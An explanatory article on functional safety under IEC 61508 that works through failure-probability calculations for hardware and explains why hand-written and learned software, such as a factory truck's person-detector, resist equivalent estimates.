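# Estimating the probability of dangerous undetected faults in AI-based control software

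## What is being estimated, and how it is calculated for hardware

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with control systems that keep machinery from hurting people, such as the circuit that shuts down a boiler when the pressure gets too high, or the interlock that stops a press when someone opens the guard. Its main standard is IEC 61508, written by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for use in all industries. Under the standard, engineers set a maximum probability of dangerous failure for such a system and show by calculation that the hardware design meets it. There is no agreed equivalent calculation for software, and the problem is harder when the software learns its behaviour from data. Estimating the probability of dangerous undetected faults in AI-based control software means trying to find a defensible figure, or a good reason to do without one.

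The figures below come from the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which is the edition in force. Voting on its successor, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026. It will likely be available in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page.

### Faults and failures in a factory truck

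A driverless truck carries pallets through a factory and must stop when a person is ahead. It has a forward-facing camera, a person-detector trained on example images, a hand-coded controller, and a brake. The detector marks the position of any person in the picture. The controller compares the distance to the person with the truck's speed and applies the brake when the gap is too short. IEC 61508 calls a task like this a safety function, meaning one intended to reach or keep a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives emergency stops and protective stops as examples.

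A fault is a defect in the truck, whether or not it has caused any wrong behaviour yet. A failure is the wrong behaviour itself. A cracked brake spring is a fault, and so is a wrong distance limit in the controller's code. Either can exist for years without causing a failure, as long as the spring holds or the truck never meets a situation in which the limit matters.

Whether a failure is dangerous depends on what the part has to do. The international report ISO/TR 12489 defines a dangerous failure as one that tends to impede the safety action (the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, reprints the definition on its *Random Failure* page). A valve that will not close is dangerous only if the safety action requires it to close. On the truck, a brake that will not grip is dangerous, but one that jams on only delays production.

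Control systems can detect many dangerous failures themselves. For example, a truck's controller can run a small current through the brake's coil every second and, if it finds a broken wire, halt the truck before anyone is at risk. Engineers call that failure dangerous but detected. If the brake pads have seized but the coil is intact, the self-check passes and the failure is dangerous and undetected. It stays undetected until a technician tries the brake at the next scheduled inspection (a proof test), or until a person steps out in front of the truck. A person-detector that misses someone in an unusual posture also fails dangerously and undetected, because the camera, processor and memory all pass their checks.

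IEC 61508 classifies every failure as either random or systematic. A random hardware failure comes from wear or physical damage. Nobody can say when a given spring will snap, but engineers can measure the rate at which many springs fail and use it in a calculation. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or code, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* concludes from the standard's notes that all software failures are systematic. Code does not wear out, so a program that gives the wrong answer to some input would have done so from the start.

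The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996 shows how differently the two kinds of fault behave. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016) reports that the guidance software tried to convert a number into a 16-bit format too small to hold it, and the computer shut down. The rocket carried a second computer in case the first failed, but it had identical hardware and software, so the same number shut it down too. The two shutdowns came within a fraction of a second of each other, and no part had broken. An identical spare protects well against a component wearing out, but not against a design mistake, because the spare contains the same mistake.

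### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades safety functions in four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. Each level corresponds to a range of permitted probabilities of dangerous failure. The table takes these ranges from *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* and the matching risk-reduction factors from *SIL Calculations* (2024), training slides by The 61508 Association, an industry group.

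| SIL | Average probability of dangerous failure on demand | Risk reduction factor (on demand) | Average frequency of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | over 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | over 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | over 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | over 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

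The probability on demand applies to functions that are needed rarely, which the standard takes to mean no more than once a year. The hourly frequency applies to functions in frequent or constant use. Which measure applies to a truck can depend on where it works. In a fenced aisle where somebody strays in every few years, stopping for a person is a low-demand function. On an open factory floor, people cross the truck's path many times in a shift, so the hourly frequency applies. SIL 3 then means fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours, or about 1,140 years, of continuous running.

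The lower edge of the SIL 4 band is a limit on claims. The standard does not let anyone claim better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands, or one in a billion hours, but a system may actually fail less often.

Engineers set a SIL through a hazard analysis. As Carrone describes the procedure, they list the hazards that the machine and its ordinary controls create, estimate the risk of each, and compare it with the risk they have decided to tolerate. If the risk is too high, they either redesign the machine and repeat the analysis or add a safety function. For a safety function, they specify what it must do and its SIL, which is how reliably it must do it.

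Suppose a person strays into the fenced aisle once in five years, a truck with no stopping function would hit them, and the company tolerates one such collision in 10,000 years. The stopping function then has to cut the risk by a factor of 2,000. It may therefore fail on at most one demand in 2,000, a probability of 5×10⁻⁴, which is a SIL 3 requirement.

Analysts often lack figures as definite as these. Guidance for the process industry from IEC (2016) includes an alternative called the risk graph. A team grades a hazard by factors such as how bad the injury would be and how often people are exposed, then reads the SIL off the graph. The guidance covers who should sit on the team and how to calibrate the graph. Setting the target therefore involves a good deal of judgement, before anybody calculates whether a design meets it.

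The SIL applies to the whole function, from camera to brake. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, point out that any software that helps carry out the function inherits the function's SIL. The truck's detector and controller must therefore meet the same requirement as its brake.

### The calculation for one channel

A channel is a single chain of parts that can do the job by itself. In the fenced aisle, the truck's brake is one channel, and we assume that its dangerous undetected failures occur at a rate of 2×10⁻⁷ per hour. A technician tests the brake once a year (every 8,760 hours) and repairs it if it has failed.

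Just after a test the brake is known to work, so the probability that it is in a failed state is zero. From then on the probability climbs almost in a straight line, because each hour adds another 2×10⁻⁷, and just before the next test it reaches the rate multiplied by the interval, or about 1.75×10⁻³. The test resets it to zero. Plotted over several years the curve looks like the teeth of a saw. A person may stray into the aisle at any point along it, so the figure that matters is the average height, which is half the peak:

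average probability of failure on demand ≈ (dangerous undetected failure rate × test interval) ÷ 2

= (2×10⁻⁷ × 8,760) ÷ 2 ≈ 8.8×10⁻⁴

This probability is inside the SIL 3 band. It also equals the average share of time for which the brake is out of action. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* uses this equivalence to compute it. Here the share is about 7.7 hours a year, averaged over all brakes. Roughly one brake in 570 fails unnoticed during a given year and then stays out of action for six months on average, while the others work throughout.

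The full formula, which The 61508 Association sets out from part 6 of the standard, has two more terms. The first adds the time to repair a failure once the test has found it. The second covers detected failures, which disable the brake only for as long as the repair takes. With an eight-hour repair, the first term changes the answer by about 0.2 percent, so engineers often leave it out of a rough estimate.

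The designer can also use the short formula to see what to change. The fenced aisle needed 5×10⁻⁴, so a brake at 8.8×10⁻⁴ is in the right SIL band but misses the target. Testing the brake every six months halves the figure to 4.4×10⁻⁴, while testing it every two years doubles it to 1.75×10⁻³, which is only SIL 2.

On the open factory floor, the next person arrives within minutes of the brake failing, long before a technician does, so periodic testing gives no protection. For a part with a constant failure rate, the hourly frequency of dangerous failure is simply that rate. Here it is 2×10⁻⁷, which falls in the SIL 2 band, so an identical brake is rated SIL 3 in one aisle and SIL 2 in another. For machinery, where frequent demand is common, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026) provides a more detailed method for one-channel and two-channel systems.

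A safety function depends on a sensor, logic and an actuator. If these fail independently and rarely, the failure probability of the whole function is close to the sum of theirs. The 61508 Association works through a real type of system, which shuts off a process line when the pressure gets too high. It has three pressure transmitters, any two of which suffice, duplicated electronics, and two valves, either of which can close the line. The total is 1.29×10⁻³, or SIL 2, of which the valves contribute 1.05×10⁻³. The electronics that run the program contribute 1.9×10⁻⁶, about 0.15% of the total. That figure covers only physical failure of the modules, and no part of the total accounts for mistakes in the program.

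The same example gives an idea of how far to trust the result. The first calculation uses a standard allowance for events that disable duplicate parts together, and it assumes that the yearly test finds every failure. With a larger allowance for the transmitters and electronics, and tests that miss some failures, the total rises to 3.39×10⁻³, about 2.6 times the first result. The system is still in SIL 2, but only because each SIL band spans a factor of ten.

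The choice of mathematical method matters much less. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (Brissaud and Oliveira, 2015) applied four quite different techniques to the same hypothetical systems. For a single channel with fairly ordinary parameters, the four answers ranged from 7.41×10⁻³ to 7.46×10⁻³. The largest disagreement in the study, 28.5 percent, came from using an approximate formula outside its valid range. All four techniques started from the same failure rates, so their agreement shows that the mathematics is settled, but not that the rates are right.

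In their single-channel case, a proof test every six months finds 90 percent of the failures that the diagnostics miss. The other 10 percent stay hidden for the full eight years of the study. Multiplying out the inputs shows that this 10 percent accounts for nearly two-thirds of the final probability, so rare failures that no test can find may easily contribute more to it than common ones that a test can find every six months.

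### What the calculation depends on

This calculation depends on some facts about hardware. The first is that manufacturers make parts in quantity. A rate of 2×10⁻⁷ per hour is one failure in 570 years, which nobody can establish by watching one brake. With 10,000 identical brakes in service, though, the manufacturer collects almost 88 million hours of operating data a year and can expect 17 or 18 hidden failures in that time, enough for a usable estimate. In the pressure example, the transmitter and valve rates come from a published handbook of reliability data, and the rates for the electronics come from the manufacturers' certificates.

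The failure rate must also be constant. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, list among the standard's assumptions that times to failure follow an exponential distribution. This means that a brake that has worked for five years is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. Real brakes do age, but maintenance crews keep the assumption roughly true by replacing them before wear makes failure more likely.

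Engineers also need to know how a part can fail so that they can design a test that reveals the failure. The offshore industry's data on shut-off valves are good enough to give percentages. The valve does not close in 32 percent of failures, leaks internally in 15 percent, and closes slowly in 11 percent, with other faults making up the rest. A test that strokes and times the valve and includes a visual inspection, but no leak test, therefore finds 85 percent of failures. The 61508 Association derives its figure for valve tests this way.

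Finally, repair has to restore the part to its original condition. A new brake of the same type has the same failure rate as the old one, so the saw-tooth starts again from zero and the records from before the repair still apply.

Even for hardware, the number alone is not enough to support a SIL claim. A brochure from ABB, which sells safety equipment, lists two further conditions: limits on the architecture, which concern spare channels and the share of failures that are safe, and systematic capability, a grade for how strictly the maker guarded against design mistakes.

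### Components that learn from data

The truck's controller is conventional software. A programmer wrote a rule that the truck must brake if the distance is below a set limit, and a colleague can read that line and check it. Nobody could write the person-detector that way, because no one can state in rules what people look like from every angle and in every light. The detector is a learned component, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data. Egawa and Mariani divide the making and use of a learned component into three stages: acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data, and producing outputs.

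For the truck, developers collect many thousands of images of factory floors, and people mark every person in them. The detector is typically a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers. In training, a program repeatedly runs the network on the marked images, measures how far its answers are from the marks, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. The developers then hold the numbers fixed and install the network in the truck. They test the network on images they kept out of the training and count its mistakes. If the detector misses 20 of the 10,000 people in those images, its miss rate on pictures of that kind is 0.2 percent.

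The finished network contains no line of code that defines a person, and its quality depends on the images used to train it. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the international technical report on AI and functional safety (reprinted in full as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024)), warns that a model is wrong wherever its training data leave out important cases. It adds that adding more examples of common situations can make a model fit rare but equally real ones less well. A detector trained mostly on people walking upright may do very well on its test images and still miss a mechanic lying on the floor beside a machine.

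## Why software has no equivalent calculation, and what AI adds

An engineer can't use the brake's formula for the truck's controller because there are no values to enter. No handbook lists a failure rate for wrong distance limits, and a yearly test of the code always gives the same result. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, explains that software is pure design, with no physical source of failure, so the reliability theory that engineers developed for hardware does not apply to it.

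### Where the hardware conditions fail

Engineers can get a usable failure rate from ten thousand brakes because each brake has its own small flaws and they fail at different times. Copies of the controller's code all have the same flaws, so if the distance limit is wrong for a truck on a ramp, it is wrong in every truck. A large fleet is still useful because it meets unusual situations sooner than a single truck would. But after the first dangerous failure, the manufacturer will correct the code in all the trucks, and the hours recorded until then will be for a program that is no longer in use.

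Code also does not wear out. The brake's saw-tooth curve climbs because brakes can fail between inspections, whereas the controller's faults were there at delivery. As long as the truck's work stays the same, the chance that the next demand triggers one of those faults is the same in the fifth year as in the first. Repeating the same hundred test stops every six months instead of every year therefore halves the brake's average probability of failure but does not change the code's.

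Engineers who test physical parts can also rely on continuity. A brake that holds the truck with a load of one tonne and with a load of two will hold it with one and a half. Software can work for one value and fail for the next. A signed 16-bit number can be 32,767 but not 32,768, and a limit of this kind led to the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) describes two faults in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. One fault took effect only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. The other was in a safety flag, which the program set by adding one to it each time. Occasionally the flag overflowed to zero, and the program then skipped its safety checks. A tester would have missed the first fault by typing slightly too slowly, and the second by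 stopping one count before the overflow.

Repair also works differently for software. Replacing a brake with one of the same type restores the old failure rate, but correcting a line of code creates a program that has never run before. The correction usually helps, but it can also add a new fault. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, points out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad correction can make the program. On this account, the conservative course is to treat the corrected program as new and count only the failure-free running since the last change. Schäbe and Braband likewise usually regard a component with a corrected bug as a different component, because their statistics require all the copies under study to be alike.

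### How a deterministic program can have a failure probability

Given the same input and the same internal state, a controller does the same thing every time, whether right or wrong. When the field was young, many experts therefore believed that software had no failure probability. In *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019), a history with first-person accounts, one pioneer recalls contractors who said that their software did not fail. The pioneer answered the experts that a program has so many possible inputs that its failures can count as a random process.

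Littlewood gives the fuller argument. A fault is "systematic" if it always causes a failure in the same circumstances, but those circumstances can still arise at unpredictable times. If the controller misjudges distances on a ramp, it will brake too late whenever a truck rolls down a ramp towards a person, but nobody knows when that will next happen. This uncertainty comes from the truck's surroundings, and it calls for a probability just as much as uncertainty about when a spring will snap.

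Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, put this into a definition. Let F be the failure set, meaning all the inputs for which the program gives an unacceptable output, and let D(x) be the probability that input x occurs in real use. Then

probability of failure = the sum of D(x) over every x in F

This is the share of real use that falls on faulty inputs. The probabilities D(x) together make up what engineers call the operational profile.

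For example, suppose trucks in three factories run identical control software, with a fault that makes them brake too late only when going down a ramp with more than 800 kilograms on board. In the first factory, one stop in 50 takes place on the ramp, and one in 100 of those involves such a load. The probability of failure on demand is therefore 1 in 5,000, or 2×10⁻⁴, which is in the SIL 3 band. The second factory has no ramp, so the probability is zero. In the third, one stop in five is on a ramp with such a load, so the probability is 0.2, which is too high even for SIL 1.

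The Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software from Ariane 4. Schäbe and Braband assume that the software ran without error on all 116 Ariane 4 missions. Ariane 5 followed a different flight path with greater horizontal acceleration, and the software failed on the first flight. The same fault had been in the software on Ariane 4, but that rocket's flights never produced the inputs that would trigger it.

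So, as Littlewood notes, an assessor knows neither which inputs make the program fail nor which inputs it will receive. Knowing only one of these can give at most a bound on the failure probability. Ray and Thakkar illustrate this with a small safety monitor that can fail only on inputs of 50 or more. They assume a distribution in which such inputs make up about 0.57 percent of use, so the failure probability cannot be higher than that, however bad the code for those inputs is. Their tool proves what it can about whole regions of inputs and runs random samples in the rest. It needs integer inputs and a known operational profile, which rules out the truck's camera. They also warn that a single failing input proves that the failure probability is above zero, but not how far above.

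The same reasoning can produce an hourly rate. Schäbe and Braband show that software failures occur at a constant average rate, with exponentially distributed gaps between them, if certain conditions hold. The surroundings must trigger the faults at random, and the pattern of use must not change. Each fault must cause failures only rarely and independently of the others. After a failure, the operator must restart the system and carry on. If all these conditions hold, "10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour" describes the code's behaviour in the same way as the brake's. But the code's rate applies only to a particular kind of site, and moving the truck can change it completely.

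The number of faults in a program is a poor guide to how often it will fail, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Littlewood reproduces data that Adams published in 1984 on faults in large IBM systems, sorted by how long each would take on average to cause a failure. About a third of the faults were in the rarest class, where each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years. At most about one percent were in the most troublesome class, where each would cause a failure about every 19 months. One fault in that class reduces reliability as much as about 3,000 of the rarest. Removing a hundred faults may therefore improve a program greatly or hardly at all. The number of faults is also a poor guide to how the failing inputs are spread out. According to *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023), one fault can create many separate regions of failing inputs,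 and several faults can share a single region.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that measuring software safety through random failures is infeasible and does little to uncover the design mistakes behind them. This is a good argument against inventing a failure rate for the controller and adding it to the brake's. It is less convincing against Littlewood, who places the randomness in the inputs and also rejects the hardware theory. The probability exists and is clearly defined, but engineers have no way to compute it from the parts of a program. They can only estimate it by observing the whole program in realistic use, and the strictest targets require more observation than anyone can carry out.

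### Requirements and coverage for a learned component

All of this applies to the person-detector as well as the controller. The detector's numbers are fixed, so it should give the same answer to the same picture, and its failure set is the set of pictures in which it misses somebody. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, say that AI systems are non-deterministic and therefore harder to test, and Khlaaf makes a similar claim about machine-learning models. Some systems do keep learning in service, but the truck's detector does not.

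Engineers cannot say exactly which pictures those are, even in principle. The controller's requirement fits in one sentence with a number in it. For the detector, the training images have to stand in for a definition of "person", so whatever they leave out is also missing from the requirement. Rueß and Burton point out that certification depends on having a correct and complete specification before operation begins, and that this assumption no longer holds for AI systems.

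Even a count of misses depends on which people are included. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) examines the usual benchmark for pedestrian detectors in cars. The benchmark includes only people who are at least 50 pixels tall in the image and at least 65 percent visible, which can leave out somebody standing directly in front of the car. On that benchmark, the ten published detectors it compares have average miss rates of 8.7 to 11 percent. For people who are less than 65 percent visible, the rates available for nine of them range from 32.6 to 53.3 percent. On the factory floor, someone might have to decide whether a pair of legs sticking out from under a machine counts as a person. That decision changes the failure set and therefore the failure probability.

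An inspector can trace the controller's distance rule to the requirement behind it, but cannot identify a group of the detector's numbers that is responsible for people lying down. This makes it hard to meet standards that call for a link between tests and requirements. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) compares a learned component with the objectives of DO-178C, the aviation software standard. It concludes that developers cannot show that their tests cover the requirements a model expresses.

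DO-178C also calls for measuring how much of the code the tests have run. This is useful for the controller, because a branch that no test has entered may contain a mistake. The detector's code mostly multiplies and adds, and it runs much the same steps for an image of a crowd as for one of a blank wall. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) observes that almost any input image gives 100 percent code coverage.

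Researchers have tried to replace it with neuron coverage, which measures how many of the network's units the tests activate. This has not worked well so far. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which higher neuron coverage did not necessarily expose more faults. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) reviews a measure called NLC. The original NLC paper set eight design requirements and found that only NLC met them all, but the review concludes that NLC is not a coverage criterion.

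If a network has few enough possible inputs, developers can avoid the problem by trying every one. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) does this for a network whose correct answers are available in lookup tables, and stores every deviation so that the system can correct it. This is impossible for a network that takes camera images, because the number of possible colour pictures of 640 by 640 pixels has almost three million digits. Theory provides limits on how much worse a network can do on new inputs than on its training data, but according to the same paper, EASA, the European aviation regulator, acknowledges in its guidance that these limits are typically too loose for large networks.

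### Errors without defects

When the controller gives a wrong answer, somebody made a mistake, and a programmer can find and correct it. The detector that missed 20 people out of 10,000 may contain no such mistake. The hardware works, the code does its arithmetic correctly, and the developers followed their procedure. Training reduces the errors but rarely eliminates them. Rueß and Burton note that a network can be wrong even on inputs from its own training data.

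To some extent the developers choose how many people the detector will miss. It gives every possible person in an image a confidence score, and the developers set a threshold below which the controller ignores them. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured this trade-off for a standard detector on road images. They set a separate threshold for each kind of weather or light, so that the detector would miss no more than 20 percent of objects. The detector then raised 1.6 false alarms per image in the easiest conditions and 117 in the hardest. A truck whose detector raised 117 false alarms per image would never move, so its developers have to accept some misses to make it usable.

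It is then hard to say whether a fault caused the system to miss a person. The car industry has split the question between two standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in hardware and software, while ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a perception module that fails to identify objects on the road without any hardware or software fault.

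*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) uses "insufficiency" for a harmful property of a trained network that is inherent to the technology. It discusses five insufficiencies, including poor performance on unfamiliar data and sensitivity to small disturbances, and finds that ISO 26262 covers none of them.

Ray and Thakkar's sum doesn't depend on what the cause of a failure is called, because the failure set includes every picture in which the detector misses somebody. But much of safety engineering consists of finding and removing faults, and here there may be no fault to remove.

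The images the detector gets wrong may also be very similar to ones it gets right. A hand-written rule changes its output at limits that a programmer chose and a tester can look up, but nobody knows where a network's limits are. *Albireo* (2026), a paper on object detection in video, describes "detector flicker", in which an object detected with confidence in one frame scores below the threshold in the next, though it is still visible and the light, blur or apparent size has changed only slightly. A truck's detector might find a person at five metres and lose them at 4.9, and if the misses come in runs, the following frames will not correct the error.

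A detector's confidence scores can be read as probabilities only if it is well calibrated, meaning that findings with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80 percent of the time. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors in changed conditions, reports that the scores often stop matching accuracy when the pictures differ from those used for calibration, and that wrong answers can then get high scores. The scores also apply only to things the detector has found, so if it misses a person, there may be no score to reveal the error.

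### Dependence on data, and retraining

The controller's distance rule is equally valid in any factory with the same floor and trucks, but the detector's performance depends on how closely the site resembles its training images. If those images came from a plant where everyone wears a yellow vest, the network may have come to rely on yellow and may be less able to detect a visitor in a dark coat. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) reports that one of an orchard vehicle's methods for recognising people in camera images seemed to work on test datasets "but then not so well in the field".

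The obvious remedy is to collect pictures at the new site and retrain the network. Retraining weakens earlier evidence far more than correcting the controller does. A programmer who changes one line can often argue that the rest of the program behaves as before, whereas retraining can alter all of the network's parameters at once. If the developers add pictures of mechanics lying on the floor, the new detector may find such mechanics but miss a man carrying a ladder whom the old one detected.

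*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) uses the term "negative flip" for a case that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong. Average accuracy can hide these errors. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives the example of two hypothetical updates that have the same net effect on accuracy, although one breaks one case in ten that used to work and the other breaks three in ten. The paper is about malware, but the same arithmetic applies to any classifier.

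Retraining can produce a different network even from unchanged data, because training usually starts from random numbers. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how this affects certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that small disturbances to an input will not change the network's answer. Over ten random starting points, certified robustness had a standard deviation of 28.8 percent, with a gap of 83 percent between best and worst. The paper cites a 2021 study by Picard in which the accuracy of image classifiers varied by only 0.5 percent over 50 starting points. The two studies used different networks, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that two detectors with almost the same test score can differ a lot in how they respond to small changes in the input. Littlewood's rule of treating a changed program as new seems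 even more appropriate for a retrained network.

### Misses that leave no trace

Schäbe and Braband require a record of every failure before anyone can calculate a failure rate from operating experience. Brake failures are fairly easy to record because the truck does not stop. It is harder to record when the detector misses a person, because the truck relies on that same detector to register that someone is there. A person can review the recordings afterwards and mark everyone in them, but this is slow and expensive. Most misses do no harm, because the person steps aside or the truck turns off, so nobody records them.

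A failing detector usually produces nothing, which is harder to notice than obvious nonsense. *ContextShift* (2026) altered objects in thousands of images and found that detections mostly disappeared and seldom changed to a wrong label. Shrinking the objects raised the number of missed objects per image by 106 percent.

*AegisBench* (2026) tested detectors on artificially degraded aerial search-and-rescue pictures. One detector found anywhere from 89 percent of the people to none of them, depending on the kind and strength of degradation. The positions it gave for the people it still found remained quite accurate, so someone checking only its output would have seen well-placed boxes until it found no one. In low light, the number of people it found both before and after the degradation fell from 202 to 8, and then to none.

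Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tried to recognise such misses as they happen. They ran a widely used detector, YOLOv8, on 2,693 everyday photographs containing 10,777 people. It found 64.3 percent of the people and missed more than 3,800. They then added monitors that reject pictures which look unusual compared with the training data. On the remaining pictures, the detector still found only 65.1 to 65.5 percent of people, because it was missing people in ordinary pictures.

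A monitor trained on the detector's own successes and failures did much better. With the false-alarm rate set at 5 percent, the detector found 84.5 percent of the people in the accepted pictures. It still missed about one person in six or seven without a warning. The photographs include many small and half-hidden people, so a truck's miss rate at close range could be far lower, but a miss would be just as hard to notice.

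Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, traced the errors through to the decision to stop. They placed simulated stationary robots in video of pedestrians in public places, with each person's position marked by hand. A robot had to stop whenever somebody came within half a metre. One of their stopping rules used only sideways distance, which is never greater than the true distance, so they could prove that the rule never misses a danger if it has the correct positions. It missed none with the hand-marked positions.

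They then tested the same rule in two of the scenes, using positions from a camera and a learned detector. The rule missed 38.8 percent of the dangerous moments in one scene and 70.6 percent in the other, mostly because the detector found only 43 and 26 percent of the people. The cameras looked down from a height, an angle at which this detector performs poorly, so the percentages can't be applied to a factory truck. But the truck also depends on a simple rule that an engineer can prove correct and a detector, supplying the rule's input, for which no such proof is available.

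The table compares the truck's brake, controller and detector on the points that matter for an estimate.

| | Hardware (brake) | Hand-written software (controller) | Learned software (person-detector) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why it fails | Wear or physical damage | A mistake in specification, design or code | Gaps in the data and errors left after training, as well as ordinary coding mistakes |
| What is random | When the part breaks | When a triggering input arrives | When a triggering input arrives, and which network a training run produces |
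| What many copies provide | Independent samples of a failure rate | More experience of one design | More experience of one design, if the sites resemble each other |
| Effect of repeating the same test | Finds parts that have failed since the last test | None, if the code is unchanged | None, if the network is unchanged |
| Effect of repair | Restores the original failure rate | Creates a new program, often with a small and traceable change | Creates a new network, which may behave differently on any input |
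| Requirement to check against | Complete, with measurable limits | Can be complete for a simple function | Incomplete, with example images in place of a definition |
| Value of code coverage | Does not apply | Shows which parts of the program the tests have run | Almost none, since nearly any image runs all the code |
| Meaning of a wrong output | The part has failed | The program contains a fault | Possibly no fault, only one of the errors that developers expect |
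| How a failure comes to light | Self-checks, inspection or visible malfunction | Comparison with the written rule | Usually only if a person or another sensor supplies the right answer |
| Source of a failure probability | Calculation from measured part failure rates | Observation of the whole program in realistic use | Observation in realistic use, with correct answers from an outside source |

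## The view that strict development makes the remaining probability negligible

Few developers of safety software estimate its failure probability by observing the whole program in realistic use, because the main standards do not require it. The standards set rules for specifying, writing and checking the program, with stricter rules where a failure would do more harm. If an assessor is satisfied that the developers followed the rules, the program is accepted without anyone estimating its failure rate.

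### The case for rules in place of a number

If a controller brakes too late on a ramp, it is because somebody entered the wrong distance limit or left ramps out of the requirements. People make such mistakes at known stages of a project, and each stage has checks that can catch them. A reviewer who compares the requirements with the hazard analysis may notice that ramps are missing. A tester who tries distances just above and just below the limit will find out whether the programmer wrote "less than" where the requirement was "less than or equal to". Each check finds some mistakes that the others miss, so more checks and stricter ones should leave fewer mistakes in the program. Checks cost money, so it makes sense to spend the most on the software that could do the most harm.

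A failure rate does not help with this work. A programmer who learns that the controller fails on one stop in 5,000 still does not know that the ramp causes the failures. The rate also comes late, because someone has to run the finished program for a long time to measure it.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, defend this view against the statisticians. An engineer who asks them for the reliability of a program can expect the answer 1 or 0, because the program is either right or wrong. They would rely on formal methods, meaning mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. A tester can try only some combinations of distance and speed, whereas a proof covers all of them, including the one value at which a number overflows. As far as the proof reaches, there is no remaining probability to estimate. (Tudor's company sells a tool for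 such proofs.)

A proof can show only that software meets its specification, and Daniels and Tudor regard requirements as the weak link in aviation software. In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw after its ground spoilers and thrust reversers, which help slow the aircraft, came on late. They were late because the software met a requirement to wait until there was weight on both main landing gear legs. Under this view, strict development has to begin with the hazard analysis and the requirements, before anyone writes code.

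### How IEC 61508-3 grades the work

Part 3 of IEC 61508 sets requirements for every phase of a software project, from safety requirements through design, coding and testing to later modification. An annex lists techniques for each phase and rates each one at each SIL as highly recommended, recommended, neutral or not recommended. For example, it recommends tests that run every branch of the code at SIL 1 and 2, and highly recommends them at SIL 3 and 4. A developer may leave out a highly recommended technique but has to record the reason.

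Another annex grades how convincing a technique's result should be, using three levels of rigour, and suggests a minimum level for each SIL. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors and developers, reproduces the levels and the minimums.

| Level of rigour | What it means | Examples | Suggested minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
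| R1 | No objective criteria for acceptance, or only limited ones | Black-box testing based on judgement, field trials | SIL 1 and SIL 2 |
| R2 | Objective criteria that can give high confidence | Testing with measured coverage | SIL 3, where such a technique is available |
| R3 | Systematic reasoning that the property holds | Formal proof | None by name, but SIL 4 calls for the highest rigour available |

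The standard also requires the software's assessors to be more independent at higher SILs. At SIL 1, the assessor need only be someone who took no part in the work. At SIL 3, the assessor should come from a separate department or a separate organisation, and at SIL 4 the assessor must come from a separate organisation. The choice at SIL 3 depends on factors such as how complex and new the design is, so a team using unfamiliar technology should expect to need a separate organisation.

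The truck's stopping function in the fenced aisle is SIL 3, so the developers of its controller would measure their test coverage and justify any branch that the tests never entered. An assessor from outside the department would review the evidence for each requirement. The guide lists these requirements, which it calls "targets of evaluation", over some 80 pages. Developers may use techniques that the guide does not mention if the assessor agrees that they suit the purpose and the SIL.

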